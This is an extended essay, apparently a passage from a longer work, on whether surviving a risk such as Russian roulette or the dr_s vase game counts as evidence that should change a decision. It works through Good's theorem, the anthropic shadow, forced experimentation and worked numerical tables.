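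Good's theorem therefore gives nobody a reason to take a deadly risk to learn how deadly it is. This doesn't count against the theorem. According to Wheeler, Bayesians usually respond to an apparent exception by looking for a hidden drawback to learning, and here the drawback is the obvious risk of death.

A woman who has already survived is in a different position, because she can use her evidence without taking the risk again. Ayer had asked why we should use the evidence we already have, and critics could say that Good had instead justified gathering new evidence. Torsell explains that Good answered by treating existing evidence as a record, and consulting the record as another observation that takes almost no effort. A survivor deciding whether to take her survival into account is deciding whether to consult such a record.

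Some published counterexamples to the theorem are harder to explain away as hidden costs. In one by Ahmed and Salow, a clock has a single hand and 60 unmarked positions, and a glance tells you where the hand points only to within one position either way. If it points to 52, you learn that it points to 51, 52 or 53. Two of those are odd, so you become two-thirds confident that the position is odd. The glance misleads you in the same way at every position. Suppose you are offered two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and returning a dollar if it wins. Without looking, you should decline both. If you look, you will buy the one that loses. You can't correct for this afterwards, because you don't know exactly which evidence you received. Good's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the possible results never overlap.

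Their other example concerns people who value certainty more than expected utility theory allows. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. In both choices, the options differ in only 11 cases out of 100. Telling these people whether one of those 11 has come up could lead them, in at least one of the choices, to take an option they now reject. They may therefore prefer not to know.

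Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, mentions a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, until a free plot summary tells her who did it. He and Skyrms also discuss a peek into the closed box in Newcomb's problem. An open box holds a thousand dollars, and a predictor has put a million in the closed box only if she foresaw that you would take that box alone. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is a sign of, recommends taking only the closed box. It also recommends refusing the peek, because after looking you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and that would be a sign that the closed box was empty.

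Most of this need not trouble a survivor. She knows that she survived, so her evidence is not imprecise, as a glance at the clock is, and nobody has set up the danger based on a prediction of what she will do. A strong preference for certainty is more relevant, because she may well put a special value on having no chance of death, and someone with that preference cannot rely on Good's theorem.

Ahmed and Salow defend a weaker principle, that you should make your action depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. This principle holds up in their own two cases. Following it can't leave you worse off, as you now judge it, because you may choose the same action for every answer. You can also follow it without learning the answer, for example by programming a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of copper and another if it is not. A strategy such as "if I survive the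 first round, play the second" makes an action depend on an answer in the same way.

### Updates that leave the choice alone

An update can be idle, meaning that it leaves the best available action unchanged, because it does not move the belief across the threshold. The updates after the first and third empty chambers in the table were idle for this reason.

Timing can also make an update useless, as it did for the man who saw the black cloud from his train. If the woman has signed a contract for four pulls that she can't get out of, her greater confidence after the third can't change what she does. It would be useful if somebody offered to buy her out, or if a friend about to play with the same gun asked her advice.

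An update can also leave the best action unchanged by shifting probability towards worlds where the choice makes no difference. In King's deadly coin game, a player who has seven zeros behind her should be over 99% confident that her coin is harmless. Suppose someone now offers her free protection against the next flip. The protection does nothing if the coin is harmless, but it may save her life if the coin is fair. She should take it however confident she has become, just as she should have taken it before the first flip.

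When two actions do exactly equally well in some worlds, those worlds add nothing to the difference between their expected utilities, so the better action depends only on the other worlds, even if they are very improbable. But if protection lowers the player's utility even slightly, she should take it only when her risk is above some threshold. If death has a utility of −100, she should have accepted a loss of up to 25 for protection before the first flip, when her risk was 1 in 4, but no more than about 0.4 after seven zeros.

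Jessica Taylor applied this kind of reasoning to the idea that we live in a simulation. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of their own past, most people who seem to live in an early technological age may be inside one. Taylor noted that simulated people have less influence on the future than people who really live in that age, and less use for money. So it makes practical sense to act, and even to bet, as if we were not simulated. Taylor was uneasy that this seemed to make probabilities depend on how much influence people have. That worry goes away if influence counts only in the utilities, because a person can then think she is probably simulated and still give most weight, when she chooses, to the case in which she is not.

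Armstrong made a similar argument about Boltzmann brains in *Anthropics made easy?*. These are brains that form by chance out of random fluctuations, with false memories, and usually vanish at once. In a large enough universe, some of them would have exactly your present experiences. Armstrong advised ignoring the possibility that you are about to vanish, because if you are, nothing you do has any consequences.

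One of his readers objected with a choice between spending the next hour lifting weights, which would benefit you later, and eating chocolate, which you would enjoy now. If you will probably dissolve at the end of the hour, why not eat the chocolate?

This is a good objection, because the choice does make a difference in the world that is about to end. Suppose the chocolate is worth 1 whatever happens, and the weightlifting is worth 10 if you live to benefit from it. Lifting weights is better only if the chance of dissolving is below 90%, so updating your estimate of that chance could change what you should do.

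Another reader argued from survival that a Boltzmann brain should expect to be gone within a microsecond, so anyone still around to make the choice has very strong evidence that she isn't one. Someone answered that in a universe at maximum disorder, even brains that last an hour would be more common than planets like Earth. A third reader said he would lift weights because the versions of him who are not Boltzmann brains will make the same choice, and he cares much more about them. This seems the best reply, though it changes only what is at stake and not the probability that he is a Boltzmann brain.

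Armstrong's advice therefore applies only to a brain that vanishes before it can do anything. The probability matters for anyone who expects to last long enough to enjoy the chocolate. Taylor is more careful and claims only that simulated people have less influence and less use for money, so a high enough probability of being simulated could still change the best action.

### Sticking to a plan that uses the evidence

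A player who has planned properly won't revise her plan when she survives, because she has already decided what to do in that case. This may be another reason why people mistakenly think the evidence from survival has no practical use.

In the comments on *Anthropically Blind*, dr_s described a game that shows what is wrong with this. A player can face up to two rounds of Russian roulette with a gun that has one bullet and an unknown number of chambers. She gets the largest prize for surviving both rounds, a smaller one for stopping after the first, and the smallest for never starting. According to dr_s, the anthropic shadow implies that she learns nothing about the gun from surviving the first round, because she could use the information only if she had survived.

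Suppose the gun has either two chambers or a hundred, with equal probability, and the player spins the cylinder before each round. Her chance of surviving a round is 0.5 or 0.99, respectively. Surviving both rounds is worth 100, stopping after one is worth 80, not starting is worth 50, and dying is worth 0. Before the game, she compares three plans.

| Plan | Expected payoff with two chambers | Expected payoff with a hundred chambers | Average |
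|---|---|---|---|
| Never start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Play one round, then stop | 40 | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Play both rounds | 25 | 98.0 | 61.5 |

The best plan is to play both rounds. Suppose she follows it and survives the first. She can now stop and take 80, or go on.

If she ignores her survival, she still thinks the two guns are equally likely. Her chance of surviving the second round is then 74.5%, so going on has an expected payoff of 74.5, and she should stop. If she takes her survival into account, the probability that she has the hundred-chamber gun rises from 50% to 66%. Her chance of surviving the second round is then 82.6%, so she should go on.

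She planned to go on, so she hasn't revised her strategy. But her survival has changed the best action, because without that evidence she should stop.

The plan to play both rounds was right only because it already allowed for the update. A player has a 25% chance of surviving both rounds with one gun and a 98% chance with the other, which averages 61.5%. If she assumed that surviving the first round was no evidence about which gun she had, she would multiply the 74.5% chance of surviving one round by itself and get 55.5%. Playing both rounds would look worse than stopping after one, and she would choose the wrong plan.

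When another commenter said that the survivor has at least learned that the gun has more than one chamber, dr_s agreed but insisted that she learns nothing else, and that further survivals would teach her nothing. With these numbers, she knew from the start that the gun had more than one chamber, yet surviving the first round still changed what she should do.

A defender of dr_s could appeal to Good's theorem. An observation with only one possible result has no value, and a player who is still in the game can only have survived. King's point about planning ahead answers this, since a plan to ignore her survival earns 59.6 on average instead of 61.5. The game is the same when she reaches the second round, so she would lose the same advantage by ignoring the evidence then.

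Good's theorem assumes that the gambler will handle the evidence properly, which people don't always do. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, and made sure he couldn't act on that belief. A gambler who knows that a lucky escape makes her feel invulnerable might also do well to commit to a plan in advance. But she should commit to the best plan, which in this game is for a survivor to go on.

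## A game in which survival reassures but never changes the choice

In dr_s's vase game, the player should grow more confident with every pull, but surviving doesn't change the best action, unlike in the two-round game with the two-chamber or hundred-chamber gun.

The player has a revolver with six chambers, n of which hold bullets. She doesn't know n, which is a whole number from 1 to 5. Somebody spins the drum before every pull. She aims at an antique vase worth V. Each pull that lands on an empty chamber earns her a reward R, which she keeps. If the gun fires, it destroys the vase and the game ends. Before any pull, she may quit and keep the vase.

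### What each gun is worth

Suppose for now that she knows n. Her chance of an empty chamber on any pull is s = (6 − n)/6. She earns the first reward with probability s, the second with probability s², and so on. If she never quits, she can expect

R(s + s² + s³ + …) = Rs / (1 − s) = (6 − n)R / n.

| Bullets | Chance of an empty chamber | Value of never quitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 5R |
| 2 | 67% | 2R |
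| 3 | 50% | R |
| 4 | 33% | 0.5R |
| 5 | 17% | 0.2R |

Playing is better than quitting if this value is greater than V, which is true when n is less than 6R/(R + V). If the vase is worth 1.5R, she should play with one or two bullets in the gun and take the vase if there are three or more.

When she knows n, she never has a reason to play for a while and then stop. After an empty chamber she has earned R but faces the same gun and the same vase as before, so if pulling the trigger was right the first time, it is right again.

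### Quit at once or never

When she doesn't know n, her estimate of the danger changes as she plays, so it is less obvious that she should never stop. Let m be her chance of surviving the next pull, averaged over the possible guns according to how probable she thinks each one is. If she pulls once and then quits, she gets R + V with probability m and nothing otherwise. This is better than quitting now if

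m > V / (R + V).

Surviving a pull never lowers m, the average chance of survival. Bayes' rule multiplies each gun's probability by s, the chance of surviving a pull with it, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The new average is m + Var(s)/m, where Var(s) is the variance of s across the guns, and a variance is never negative. So if one more pull is worthwhile now, it will still be worthwhile after every empty chamber.

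This test can be too strict, because several pulls may be worthwhile when one is not. Suppose all five values of n are equally likely and the vase is worth 1.5R. Then m is 50%, below the 60% the test requires. Pulling once and quitting is worth only 1.25R, but never quitting is worth 1.74R, the average of the five values in the table. Playing is better than taking the vase only if she plans on at least seven pulls.

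Longer plans don't give her a reason to stop midway either. Any plan to make a fixed number of further pulls is worth more with a safer gun, and an empty chamber makes it more likely that she has one. If, before a pull, such a plan was better than quitting, it is better by an even wider margin after she survives. So she should either quit at the start or never quit.

| Empty chambers so far | Probability of one bullet | Chance the next chamber is empty | Value of never quitting |
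|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 1.74R |
| 1 | 33% | 61% | 2.48R |
| 2 | 45% | 68% | 3.06R |
| 5 | 71% | 77% | 4.05R |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 4.69R |

With a vase worth 1.5R, the best action is the same in every row, so her updates are large but not useful. If the vase were worth 2R, she should refuse to start, and she would then see no empty chambers unless somebody forced her to play.

Economists have found the same pattern in the use of new technology. In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady (2015) studied firms deciding whether to use a machine that may be prone to costly failures. Their example is the lithium-ion battery in aircraft. After these batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350.

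In the simplest version of the model, a good machine never fails, so one breakdown proves that the machine is bad. The firm's best strategy is to use the machine until it breaks down, or not to use it at all. As long as the machine keeps working, the firm grows more confident in it and moves further from the point at which stopping would be best.

Keller and Rady also found that a firm should be more willing to try the new machine than a comparison of immediate costs would suggest. Suppose the safe machine costs 1 a year, a bad new machine breaks down once a year on average and costs 2 each time, and the firm discounts future costs at 10% a year. A firm that considered only immediate costs would try the new machine if the probability that it was bad was below 50%. By their formula, a single firm that plans ahead should try it if that probability is below about 92%, because the firm can switch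 back after the first breakdown. The vase player can't limit her losses this way, because she loses the vase the first time her gun fires.

Diekert (2015), in *Threatening Thresholds*, reached a related result about natural resources that collapse if people use them too heavily. In one of his examples, whale-watching operators know that the whales tolerate the current number of boat trips, but some larger number would drive them away. If adding trips is worth the risk, the operators should add them all in the first period and then stay at the new level.

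If the whales come back, the operators learn that the new level is safe, but not how close they have come to the limit. Diekert compares them to people walking towards a cliff in the dark, who gain nothing by splitting the same distance into several steps. The operators also have more to lose after a successful increase, which makes a further one less attractive, so they gamble once and stop. The vase player repeats the same gamble, but neither has a reason to revise the original plan after surviving.

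This result depends on the collapse being equally bad however far the operators overshoot. Diekert contrasts his model with Rob's 1991 model, in which firms build capacity without knowing how much demand there is. Building far too much is very costly, so the firms should expand in stages and learn as they go.

### Taking survival for granted

dr_s was right that a willing player should never change her mind. But the original post made a stronger claim, that she gets no information from the empty chambers at all. Suppose she is about to make her sixth pull. She must have seen five empty chambers, because otherwise she would no longer be playing. So, given that she is still playing, the probability of five empty chambers is 1 whatever n is, and dr_s concluded that this sequence cannot favour one value of n over another.

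The premise is true, but the player's survival through five pulls is strong evidence about the gun. Once she knows she is still playing, she learns nothing more from the five empty chambers she has seen. Her chance of lasting five pulls is about 40% with one bullet and 1 in 7,776 with five, so her survival favours one bullet over five by 3,125 to 1.

The same goes for Thomas's Jack and the eruptions that nobody could survive.

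When readers objected, dr_s replied that a player who is still in the game either has a mostly empty gun or has been very lucky, and that this "cancels out exactly" with her probability of still being in play. Writing sₙ for the chance of surviving one pull with n bullets, the correct posterior after k empty chambers is

P(n | k empty chambers) = P(n)sₙᵏ / Σⱼ P(j)sⱼᵏ.

The denominator of this fraction is her overall chance of surviving k pulls, averaged over all the guns. It is the same for every n, so dividing by it doesn't change how the guns compare. The cancellation dr_s describes would require dividing each sₙᵏ by itself, which gives 1 for every gun and removes the difference between them.

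One reader asked why dr_s had left out the possibility of six bullets. The first empty chamber would rule out six, so why should it have no effect on the probability of five? dr_s answered that the case of six was trivial and that, once the player has excluded it, she can learn nothing else. But six bullets is just the case in which her chance of survival is zero. If the gun had a thousand chambers, then on dr_s's view an empty chamber would prove that it did not hold 1,000 bullets but would be no evidence against 999, although with 999 she had only one chance in a thousand of seeing an empty chamber.

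dr_s had another defence. A person who loses the vase goes on existing and so may feel that she can update, but the "player" ceases to exist when the game ends, and the player cannot. This is hard to accept. The woman pulling the trigger could have seen the vase break, and she would have remembered it. She can't make that possibility irrelevant by thinking of herself as a player. If she loses, she is in much the same position as one of King's ghosts, whose continued existence made no difference to the best strategy.

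### The update inside the plan

A commenter on dr_s's post proved that a player must plan as if she will update if she wants to maximise her expected utility. The proof uses a simpler version of the game, in which the gun is equally likely to hold one bullet or five.

Suppose the player plans to pull once and then, if the chamber is empty, to follow some strategy S. Let A be what S is worth from then on if the gun holds one bullet, and B what it is worth if the gun holds five. The probability that there is one bullet and the first chamber is empty is 1/2 × 5/6, or 5/12. The probability that there are five bullets and the first chamber is empty is 1/12. She sees the same thing in both cases, so she has to follow the same strategy in both. The value of her plan is

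5/12 × (R + A) + 1/12 × (R + B) = R/2 + 1/2 × (5/6 × A + 1/6 × B).

Her choice of S affects only the last bracket, which is the value of S to someone who thinks one bullet is five times as likely as five bullets. Those are the odds Bayes' rule gives after an empty chamber, so the best continuation is the one that is best at the updated odds.

The proof covers only what she should plan before the first pull, when nobody disputes that the odds are even. It doesn't assume that she ought to update, and it doesn't require the update to change her choice.

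If she plans never to quit, A is 5R and B is 0.2R. The bracket is then 4.2R and the whole plan is worth 2.6R, which is also the average of 5R and 0.2R. If she valued the rest of the game at the original even odds, she would replace 4.2R with 2.6R and conclude that the plan was worth only 1.8R. She would then contradict herself by giving the same game two different values.

The same mistake can make a player quit when she should play. In the full game, all five values of n are equally likely. A player who thinks survival is uninformative will give every pull a 50% chance of success, whatever has happened before. She will calculate that her expected reward from never quitting is R(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), or R. She would get the same answer by putting the average number of bullets, 3, into the formula (6 − n)R/n.

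The correct sum is R(0.50 + 0.31 + 0.21 + …) = 1.74R. The second term is 0.31 and not 0.25 because, if she survives the first pull, her chance of surviving the second is 61% rather than 50%. More than half of the total comes from the possibility that the gun holds one bullet, in which case she could keep collecting R for a long time.

dr_s made this mistake in the original post, reasoning that the average n is 3 and that a player should therefore never start if the vase is worth more than R. If it is worth 1.5R, a player who follows this advice will take the vase and give up an expected 0.24R.

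She could avoid the mistake without updating her beliefs, by working out the value of never quitting for each gun and averaging the five results. If she repeated that calculation before every pull without revising the probabilities, she would get 1.74R each time and rightly keep playing. After ten empty chambers her beliefs about the gun would be badly wrong, but in this game that would not make her choices any worse.

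### The players who lose before they can learn

dr_s also complained that an updating player thinks she is "safer and safer by sheer virtue of playing longer", whether or not she is. This is true of each player taken separately, since everyone who has seen five empty chambers should hold the same beliefs. It doesn't follow that the beliefs are unreliable. Suppose 7,776 people play with each of the five guns. These are the average numbers who will still be playing after five pulls:

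| Bullets in the gun | Players at the start | Still playing after five pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,776 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 7,776 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 7,776 | 243 |
| 4 | 7,776 | 32 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 1 |

As with Howard's jars, the survivors' confidence is right on average, since 71% of them do have the one-bullet gun.

But dr_s was right to worry about the other guns. If the vase is worth 1.5R, all 23,328 people with three or more bullets would have done better to take it. After five pulls, only 276 of them are still playing, and the others have lost their vases. Those 276 have good reason to think, mistakenly, that they hold safer guns.

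If each player knew before the game began how many bullets she had, those with one or two would play and the others would take the vase. The average result would be 2.3R, compared with 1.74R when nobody knows, so the information is worth 0.56R to a player. But she can't gain any of that by playing, because an empty chamber never gives her a reason to quit, and the shot that would give her a reason also destroys the vase. She also can't use what she has learned in another game, because dr_s has a new number of bullets drawn each time. In another version, dr_s loaded some blank cartridges, which can warn a player while she still has the vase.

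So some ignorance is unavoidable in this game, and dr_s was right that players will often do worse than they would if they knew the odds. They do worse because the evidence they need doesn't arrive in time to be useful, which doesn't show that the evidence survivors do have is worthless.

### Another gun on the table

The vase player's updates are useless partly because she can only continue with the same gun or quit. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford describes a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, survives a round, and has to play another round, but she may switch guns first.

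Someone who thinks she has learned nothing from surviving should be indifferent between keeping her gun and switching, so she would switch for even a trivial reward. Switching guarantees that she faces the dangerous gun once, so her chance of surviving both rounds would be about 1 in 1,000. If she keeps her first gun, her chance is about 50%.

The same choice can arise in the vase game. Suppose somebody offers the player 0.1R to swap her gun for a new one, which is equally likely to hold any number of bullets from one to five. Before her first pull she should accept, since she knows nothing that favours her own gun. After one empty chamber she should refuse, because playing on with her own gun is worth 2.48R and playing with the new one only 1.74R. Surviving has changed whether she should swap guns, though she should keep playing either way.

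### When somebody may add a bullet

Another reader changed the game so that after each empty chamber, there is a 50% chance that somebody permanently adds a bullet to the gun. The player doesn't find out whether this has happened. The reader claimed that someone who ignored her survival would stop after one or two rounds, while someone who took it into account would rightly play for longer. When dr_s doubted this, the reader told them to do the maths.

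Suppose the gun is equally likely to start with any number of bullets from one to five, no bullets can be added to a full drum, and the vase is worth 0.9R. Pulling the trigger once more and then quitting is worthwhile if the chance of an empty chamber is above 0.9/1.9, or 47.4%.

| Pull | Chance of an empty chamber if she updates on survival | Chance if she ignores survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
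| 2 | 52.8% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 53.9% | 34.2% |
| 4 | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 50.7% | 21.7% |
| 6 | 48.8% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 47.2% | 12.5% |

A player who ignores her survival considers only the bullets that somebody may have added. She pulls once and then stops, because she thinks her chance on the second pull is below 47.4%. A player who updates on her survival also allows for the added bullets, but she knows that guns with many bullets would probably have fired by now. At first, her survival outweighs the added bullets and the game looks slightly safer, but later the added bullets matter more. She should make six pulls and then quit with the vase, if she still has it.

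The player who stops after one pull can expect 0.95R, and the player who updates and plans on six can expect about 1.05R. Both could have had 0.9R by quitting immediately, so the player who updates gains about three times as much from playing.

dr_s agreed that players of this game should stop after a certain number of rounds, but thought that nothing they saw during play would affect that number. It's true that a player can work it out before she starts and never revise it. But she gets six only by allowing for what each survival will tell her about the gun. If she leaves that out, she gets one.

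By the end of the exchange, dr_s allowed that updating on survival might help in one kind of game, where the danger is greatest at the start and a player who survives the start can expect to be safe for a while. In the reader's game, by contrast, the gun never becomes safer and often becomes more dangerous. A player who updates still does better, because her survival is evidence about which gun she has and how many bullets somebody has added to it.

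## When people are made to take a risk they would have refused

If the vase is worth 4R, a player with a free choice should take it and leave. She will then never see an empty chamber, so she will never get evidence that her gun was safe. dr_s called it absurd to think that updating on survival could persuade someone like her to play, because a person who isn't playing gets no updates. That is true of anyone who was free to refuse. But if somebody makes her play, she gets the evidence she would have missed, and after enough empty chambers she should want to go on.

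### What people miss by refusing

Psychologists study a milder version of this problem, called the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a survey of the research, gives the example of restaurants. People go back to the ones they like and soon find out if they overrated one, but they stay away from a place where they ate badly, so they don't find out if the cook was just having a bad night.

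In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) showed that the effect persists even if people sample a disappointing option less often instead of abandoning it. In his example, payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Her expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of such learners end up with a negative average. A bad start counts for more than a good one because the learner collects fewer later results to dilute it.

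Bayesian learners take the size of their samples into account, and Denrell found that their estimates are right on average. But when the payoffs and the prior both follow normal distributions, most of these learners underestimate the true average, and a minority overestimate it by enough to make up the difference.

The woman who takes the vase isn't making a mistake either, since the game is worth only 1.74R to her before the first pull. One refuser in five has a one-bullet gun, which would have been worth 5R to her, and the other four are better off with the vase. She never learns which kind of gun she has, because finding out would be too dangerous.

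A short trial wouldn't help her. Keller and Rady explain why in their model of firms and unreliable machines. Suppose a firm is well past the point where it should refuse the new machine, but tries it briefly anyway. If nothing breaks, the firm becomes slightly more optimistic but should still refuse. If something breaks, the firm has even more reason to refuse. Neither result changes what the firm should do, so the information from the trial is worth nothing.

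A longer trial might change what the firm should do. In the earlier example with these machines, a firm should refuse the new machine if it is more than about 92% sure that the machine is bad. Suppose it is 97% sure, but a regulator makes it use the machine. If nothing breaks for about 13 months, its confidence that the machine is bad will have fallen to 92%, and from then on it should keep the machine by choice.

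### Five forced rounds

Suppose somebody who knows nothing about the vase player's gun makes her pull the trigger a fixed number of times, then lets her choose between playing on and quitting with the vase. As before, all five values of n are equally likely at the start.

| Empty chambers so far | Players still in the game | Value of never quitting | Best action if she is now free |
|---|---|---|---|
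| 0 | 100% | 1.74R | Take the vase |
| 1 | 50% | 2.48R | Take the vase |
| 2 | 31% | 3.06R | Take the vase |
| 3 | 21% | 3.49R | Take the vase |
| 4 | 15% | 3.81R | Take the vase |
| 5 | 11.4% | 4.05R | Play on |

The last value is the average worth of the guns held by the 4,425 survivors counted earlier:

(3,125 × 5R + 1,024 × 2R + 243 × R + 32 × 0.5R + 1 × 0.2R) / 4,425 = 4.05R.

The fifth empty chamber therefore changes the best action. The update is useful to her if she is free at that point, whereas no update could be useful to a willing player of the same game.

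She could easily miss the change if she looked only one round ahead. Pulling once more and then quitting beats quitting now only if the chance of an empty chamber is above 80%. That chance is 77% after five empty chambers and 79.7% after seven, and it passes 80% only after the eighth. A player who uses this test and is released after seven rounds will take the vase, although playing on is worth 4.40R.

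This test is too strict, as it was for the vase worth 1.5R. After five empty chambers, a plan to keep playing is worth more than the vase only if it allows for at least 15 more pulls. A player who never quits will eventually break the vase, since every gun in this game has at least one bullet. She gives it up for the rewards she expects to collect before it breaks.

If the vase is worth 5R or more, playing on is never better than quitting, however many empty chambers she has seen. Empty chambers can at most convince her that she has the one-bullet gun, and even that gun is worth only 5R. Someone forced to play with her life at stake, who values it far above the rewards, could survive a thousand rounds and still have good reason to stop.

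This changes if the gun might not work at all. If she gave that any probability at the start, a long enough run of empty chambers would eventually make playing on worthwhile, whatever finite value the vase had. One commenter on *Learning Russian Roulette* imagined all eight billion people in the world having to keep playing with one bullet in six chambers, where exactly one gun had a broken firing pin. After about 125 pulls, a survivor would be about as likely to have been lucky as to have the broken gun. After 150 pulls, a survivor should be 99% sure of having the broken gun.

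The commenter accepted that an extraordinarily lucky survivor with a working gun would be wrongly convinced that it was broken. He or she compared her to a poker player who holds four of a kind against a royal flush, and so has every reason to bet but is about to lose everything. "They are just doomed," the commenter wrote. That seems right, because any way of handling the evidence that saved her would also give the wrong answer to the far more numerous survivors whose guns really are broken.

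### A reason to continue and a reason to start

Suppose the man who made the woman play for a vase worth 4R sees her choose to keep playing after the fifth round. He says this proves he did her no harm.

She may well be glad he did it. She has collected 5R, and the rest of the game is worth another 4.05R to her, whereas without him she would have had only the vase. But he is speaking to one of the 11.4% who got this far. If he had done the same to 38,880 people, with equal numbers holding each gun, about 34,455 of them would have lost their vases by now. A person who is forced in and then plays on gets 1.74R on average, less than half of the 4R she would have kept.

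Most of the loss comes from the first few forced pulls. If he makes her pull once and then lets her go, she can expect 2.5R in total, counting the vase if she still has it. With two forced pulls this falls to 2.03R, with three to 1.85R, with four to 1.77R and with five to 1.74R. Further forced pulls don't change it, because anyone who survives that long would choose to continue anyway.

The useful update makes up for almost none of this. If she took the vase after five rounds instead of playing on, her expected payoff for the whole game would be about 1.734R. So before the first pull, the chance to act on her evidence after the fifth adds only 0.006R, and being forced to play leaves her 2.26R worse off.

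The survivor's good reason to continue also doesn't give anyone else a good reason to volunteer. Suppose a friend with a vase of her own, also worth 4R, is offered a fresh gun. The game is worth 1.74R to the friend, so she should refuse, even though the survivor is right to keep firing. The survivor has learned something about her own gun, and if she passed that gun to her friend along with its history, the friend should play.

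Forcing people to try something sometimes leaves them better off on average. Larcom, Rauch and Willems, in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied commuters who had to find new routes during a strike on the London Underground in February 2014. The strike closed only part of the network, so they could use 20 days of travel-card records to compare the commuters it affected with those it didn't. A summary from the University of Cambridge reports that about one in 20 of the affected regular commuters kept their new route afterwards. The researchers calculated that the time these commuters would save outweighed the time everyone lost in the strike.

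A made-up example shows how so few people could gain enough to outweigh everyone's losses. Suppose 20 commuters each lose 15 minutes a day for two days, or ten hours in total, and one of them finds a route that saves her six minutes a day. After 100 working days she has saved as much time as all 20 lost. The other 19 go back to their old routes and are no worse off from then on.

Those commuters could have tried another route on any morning, and some of them probably should have. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances most, which suggests that poor information had kept people on slow routes. Larcom and colleagues doubt that the time and effort of searching is enough to explain why they had not looked. The vase player, however, was right to be cautious, because she could have lost the vase, while a commuter who tries a bad route loses only a few minutes.

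### Planning for being forced

The woman's switch at the fifth round, from wanting the vase to preferring to play, can be part of a single strategy rather than a change of mind. A full strategy also covers the rounds she could reach only if somebody overrode her choice. Hers would be "take the vase if I can, but if somebody makes me play and lets me go after five or more empty chambers, play on."

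She could write this down before touching the gun. Suppose she knows she will have to make five pulls and is deciding what to do if she survives them. Averaged over the five guns, playing on adds 0.461R to the value of her plan. Taking the vase adds 4R times her 11.4% chance of still having it, or 0.455R. Playing on is better by the same ratio as 4.05R to 4R, because both values are multiplied by 11.4%.

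So a survivor who plays on is following the best plan she could have made at the start. If she decides that she learned nothing from surviving, she will still value the game at 1.74R and take the vase. That leaves her worse off by only 0.05R if she is released after five rounds, but by 0.69R after ten.

### When the force continues, or somebody else decides

The woman in the table was forced to take the risk before but is free now, so she can use the fact that she survived to choose between the vase and the game. If she were still being forced, she couldn't make that choice, but her evidence might help her with other choices.

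Suppose she must keep playing until the vase breaks, unless she can buy her freedom. Before the first pull, she should pay up to 2.26R, the value of the vase minus the value of the game. That limit falls to 1.52R after one empty chamber and to 0.19R after four. After five she should pay nothing, because she would keep playing even if she were free to stop. If nobody will sell her freedom, she may still be able to choose how to prepare for losing the vase or whether to swap her gun for another. If she has no choices left, her survival can change only what she expects.

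How the other person decided to make her play also matters. So far, the person forcing her has known nothing about her gun. Suppose instead that a guardian knows how many bullets it holds, wants the best for her, and makes her play only when that is better for her than keeping the vase. If the vase is worth 4R, he makes her play only when the gun holds one bullet. If she knows that he decides this way, she can infer from being made to play that her gun holds only one bullet, and she should go along with it from the first pull.

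A crooked dealer who wants the vase broken might do the reverse and force only those with two or more bullets to play. Then no run of empty chambers should persuade a player to go on, because the best gun she could have is worth only 2R. A survivor who doesn't ask why she had to play could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a good record. This problem doesn't arise when a strike or a coin toss decides who has to play, because neither depends on which gun she holds.

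Sometimes the person who imposed the risk also decides whether it is repeated, as when an officer sends a soldier on repeated patrols. Her safe returns are evidence about the route for both of them, and he should use them in deciding whether to send her back. He may also know about patrols that didn't return, which she might never hear about. If he questions only the soldiers who came back, he ignores the best evidence he has.

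Her survival may show that the risk he took with her was smaller than it seemed. After five empty chambers, for example, there is a 71% chance that the vase player had the one-bullet gun, in which case the game was better than the vase. But if he forced her to play without knowing which gun she had, he still made a bad decision, because at the time there was only a 20% chance that it was the one-bullet gun.

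### Why survival favours continuing

In all these cases, survival either left the best action unchanged or changed it from stopping to continuing. It could not have done the reverse, because the danger was the same in every round, so each empty chamber made continuing look better. Keller and Rady make the same point about their machines with the phrase "no news is good news."

Someone who volunteers for a dangerous game, meaning to stop if it looks too risky, will never get that warning from her own survival. She needs other evidence, such as a look inside the gun or a near miss. Only people who were forced to play can learn something useful from survival alone, because they may have started out thinking the risk was too high to accept.

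Surviving can be a reason to stop if the danger changes from round to round. Suppose the player knows that there is exactly one bullet, the vase is worth 4R, and nobody spins the drum after the first pull. Each empty chamber leaves one fewer safe chamber ahead of her. At the start, one pull followed by quitting is worth 5/6 of 5R, or 4.17R, so she should pull. A second pull is worth 4/5 of 5R, or 4R, the same as the vase. A third is worth only 3.75R, so she should quit after two empty chambers. If somebody makes her go on until she has seen five empty chambers, the next pull is certain to break the vase.

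## When the best action changes and the belief does not

The commenter who distinguished belief from strategy thought that a person must change her beliefs before she can have a reason to act differently. The man who noticed his suede shoes was a counterexample, because he had a reason to act differently without first changing his beliefs. Surviving a danger can also give someone a reason of this kind.

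### Surviving can change what is at stake

Take a revolver that everybody knows holds one bullet in six chambers, and suppose somebody spins the drum before every pull. There is no vase this time. Each empty chamber adds R to a pot, which the player may take whenever she likes, but if the gun fires she loses the whole pot. With w in the pot, one more pull is worth 5/6 × (w + R), which is more than w as long as w is below 5R. So she should pull five times and then take the money. (At exactly 5R, a sixth pull would be just as good.)

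Her chance of an empty chamber is 5/6 before the first pull and still 5/6 before the sixth, because she already knew everything about the gun and surviving taught her nothing new about it. She stops because she now has 5R to lose, up from nothing at the start.

An observation can also change her options. If she sees that the person forcing her to play has fallen asleep after the third round, she can leave, whatever she believes about the gun.

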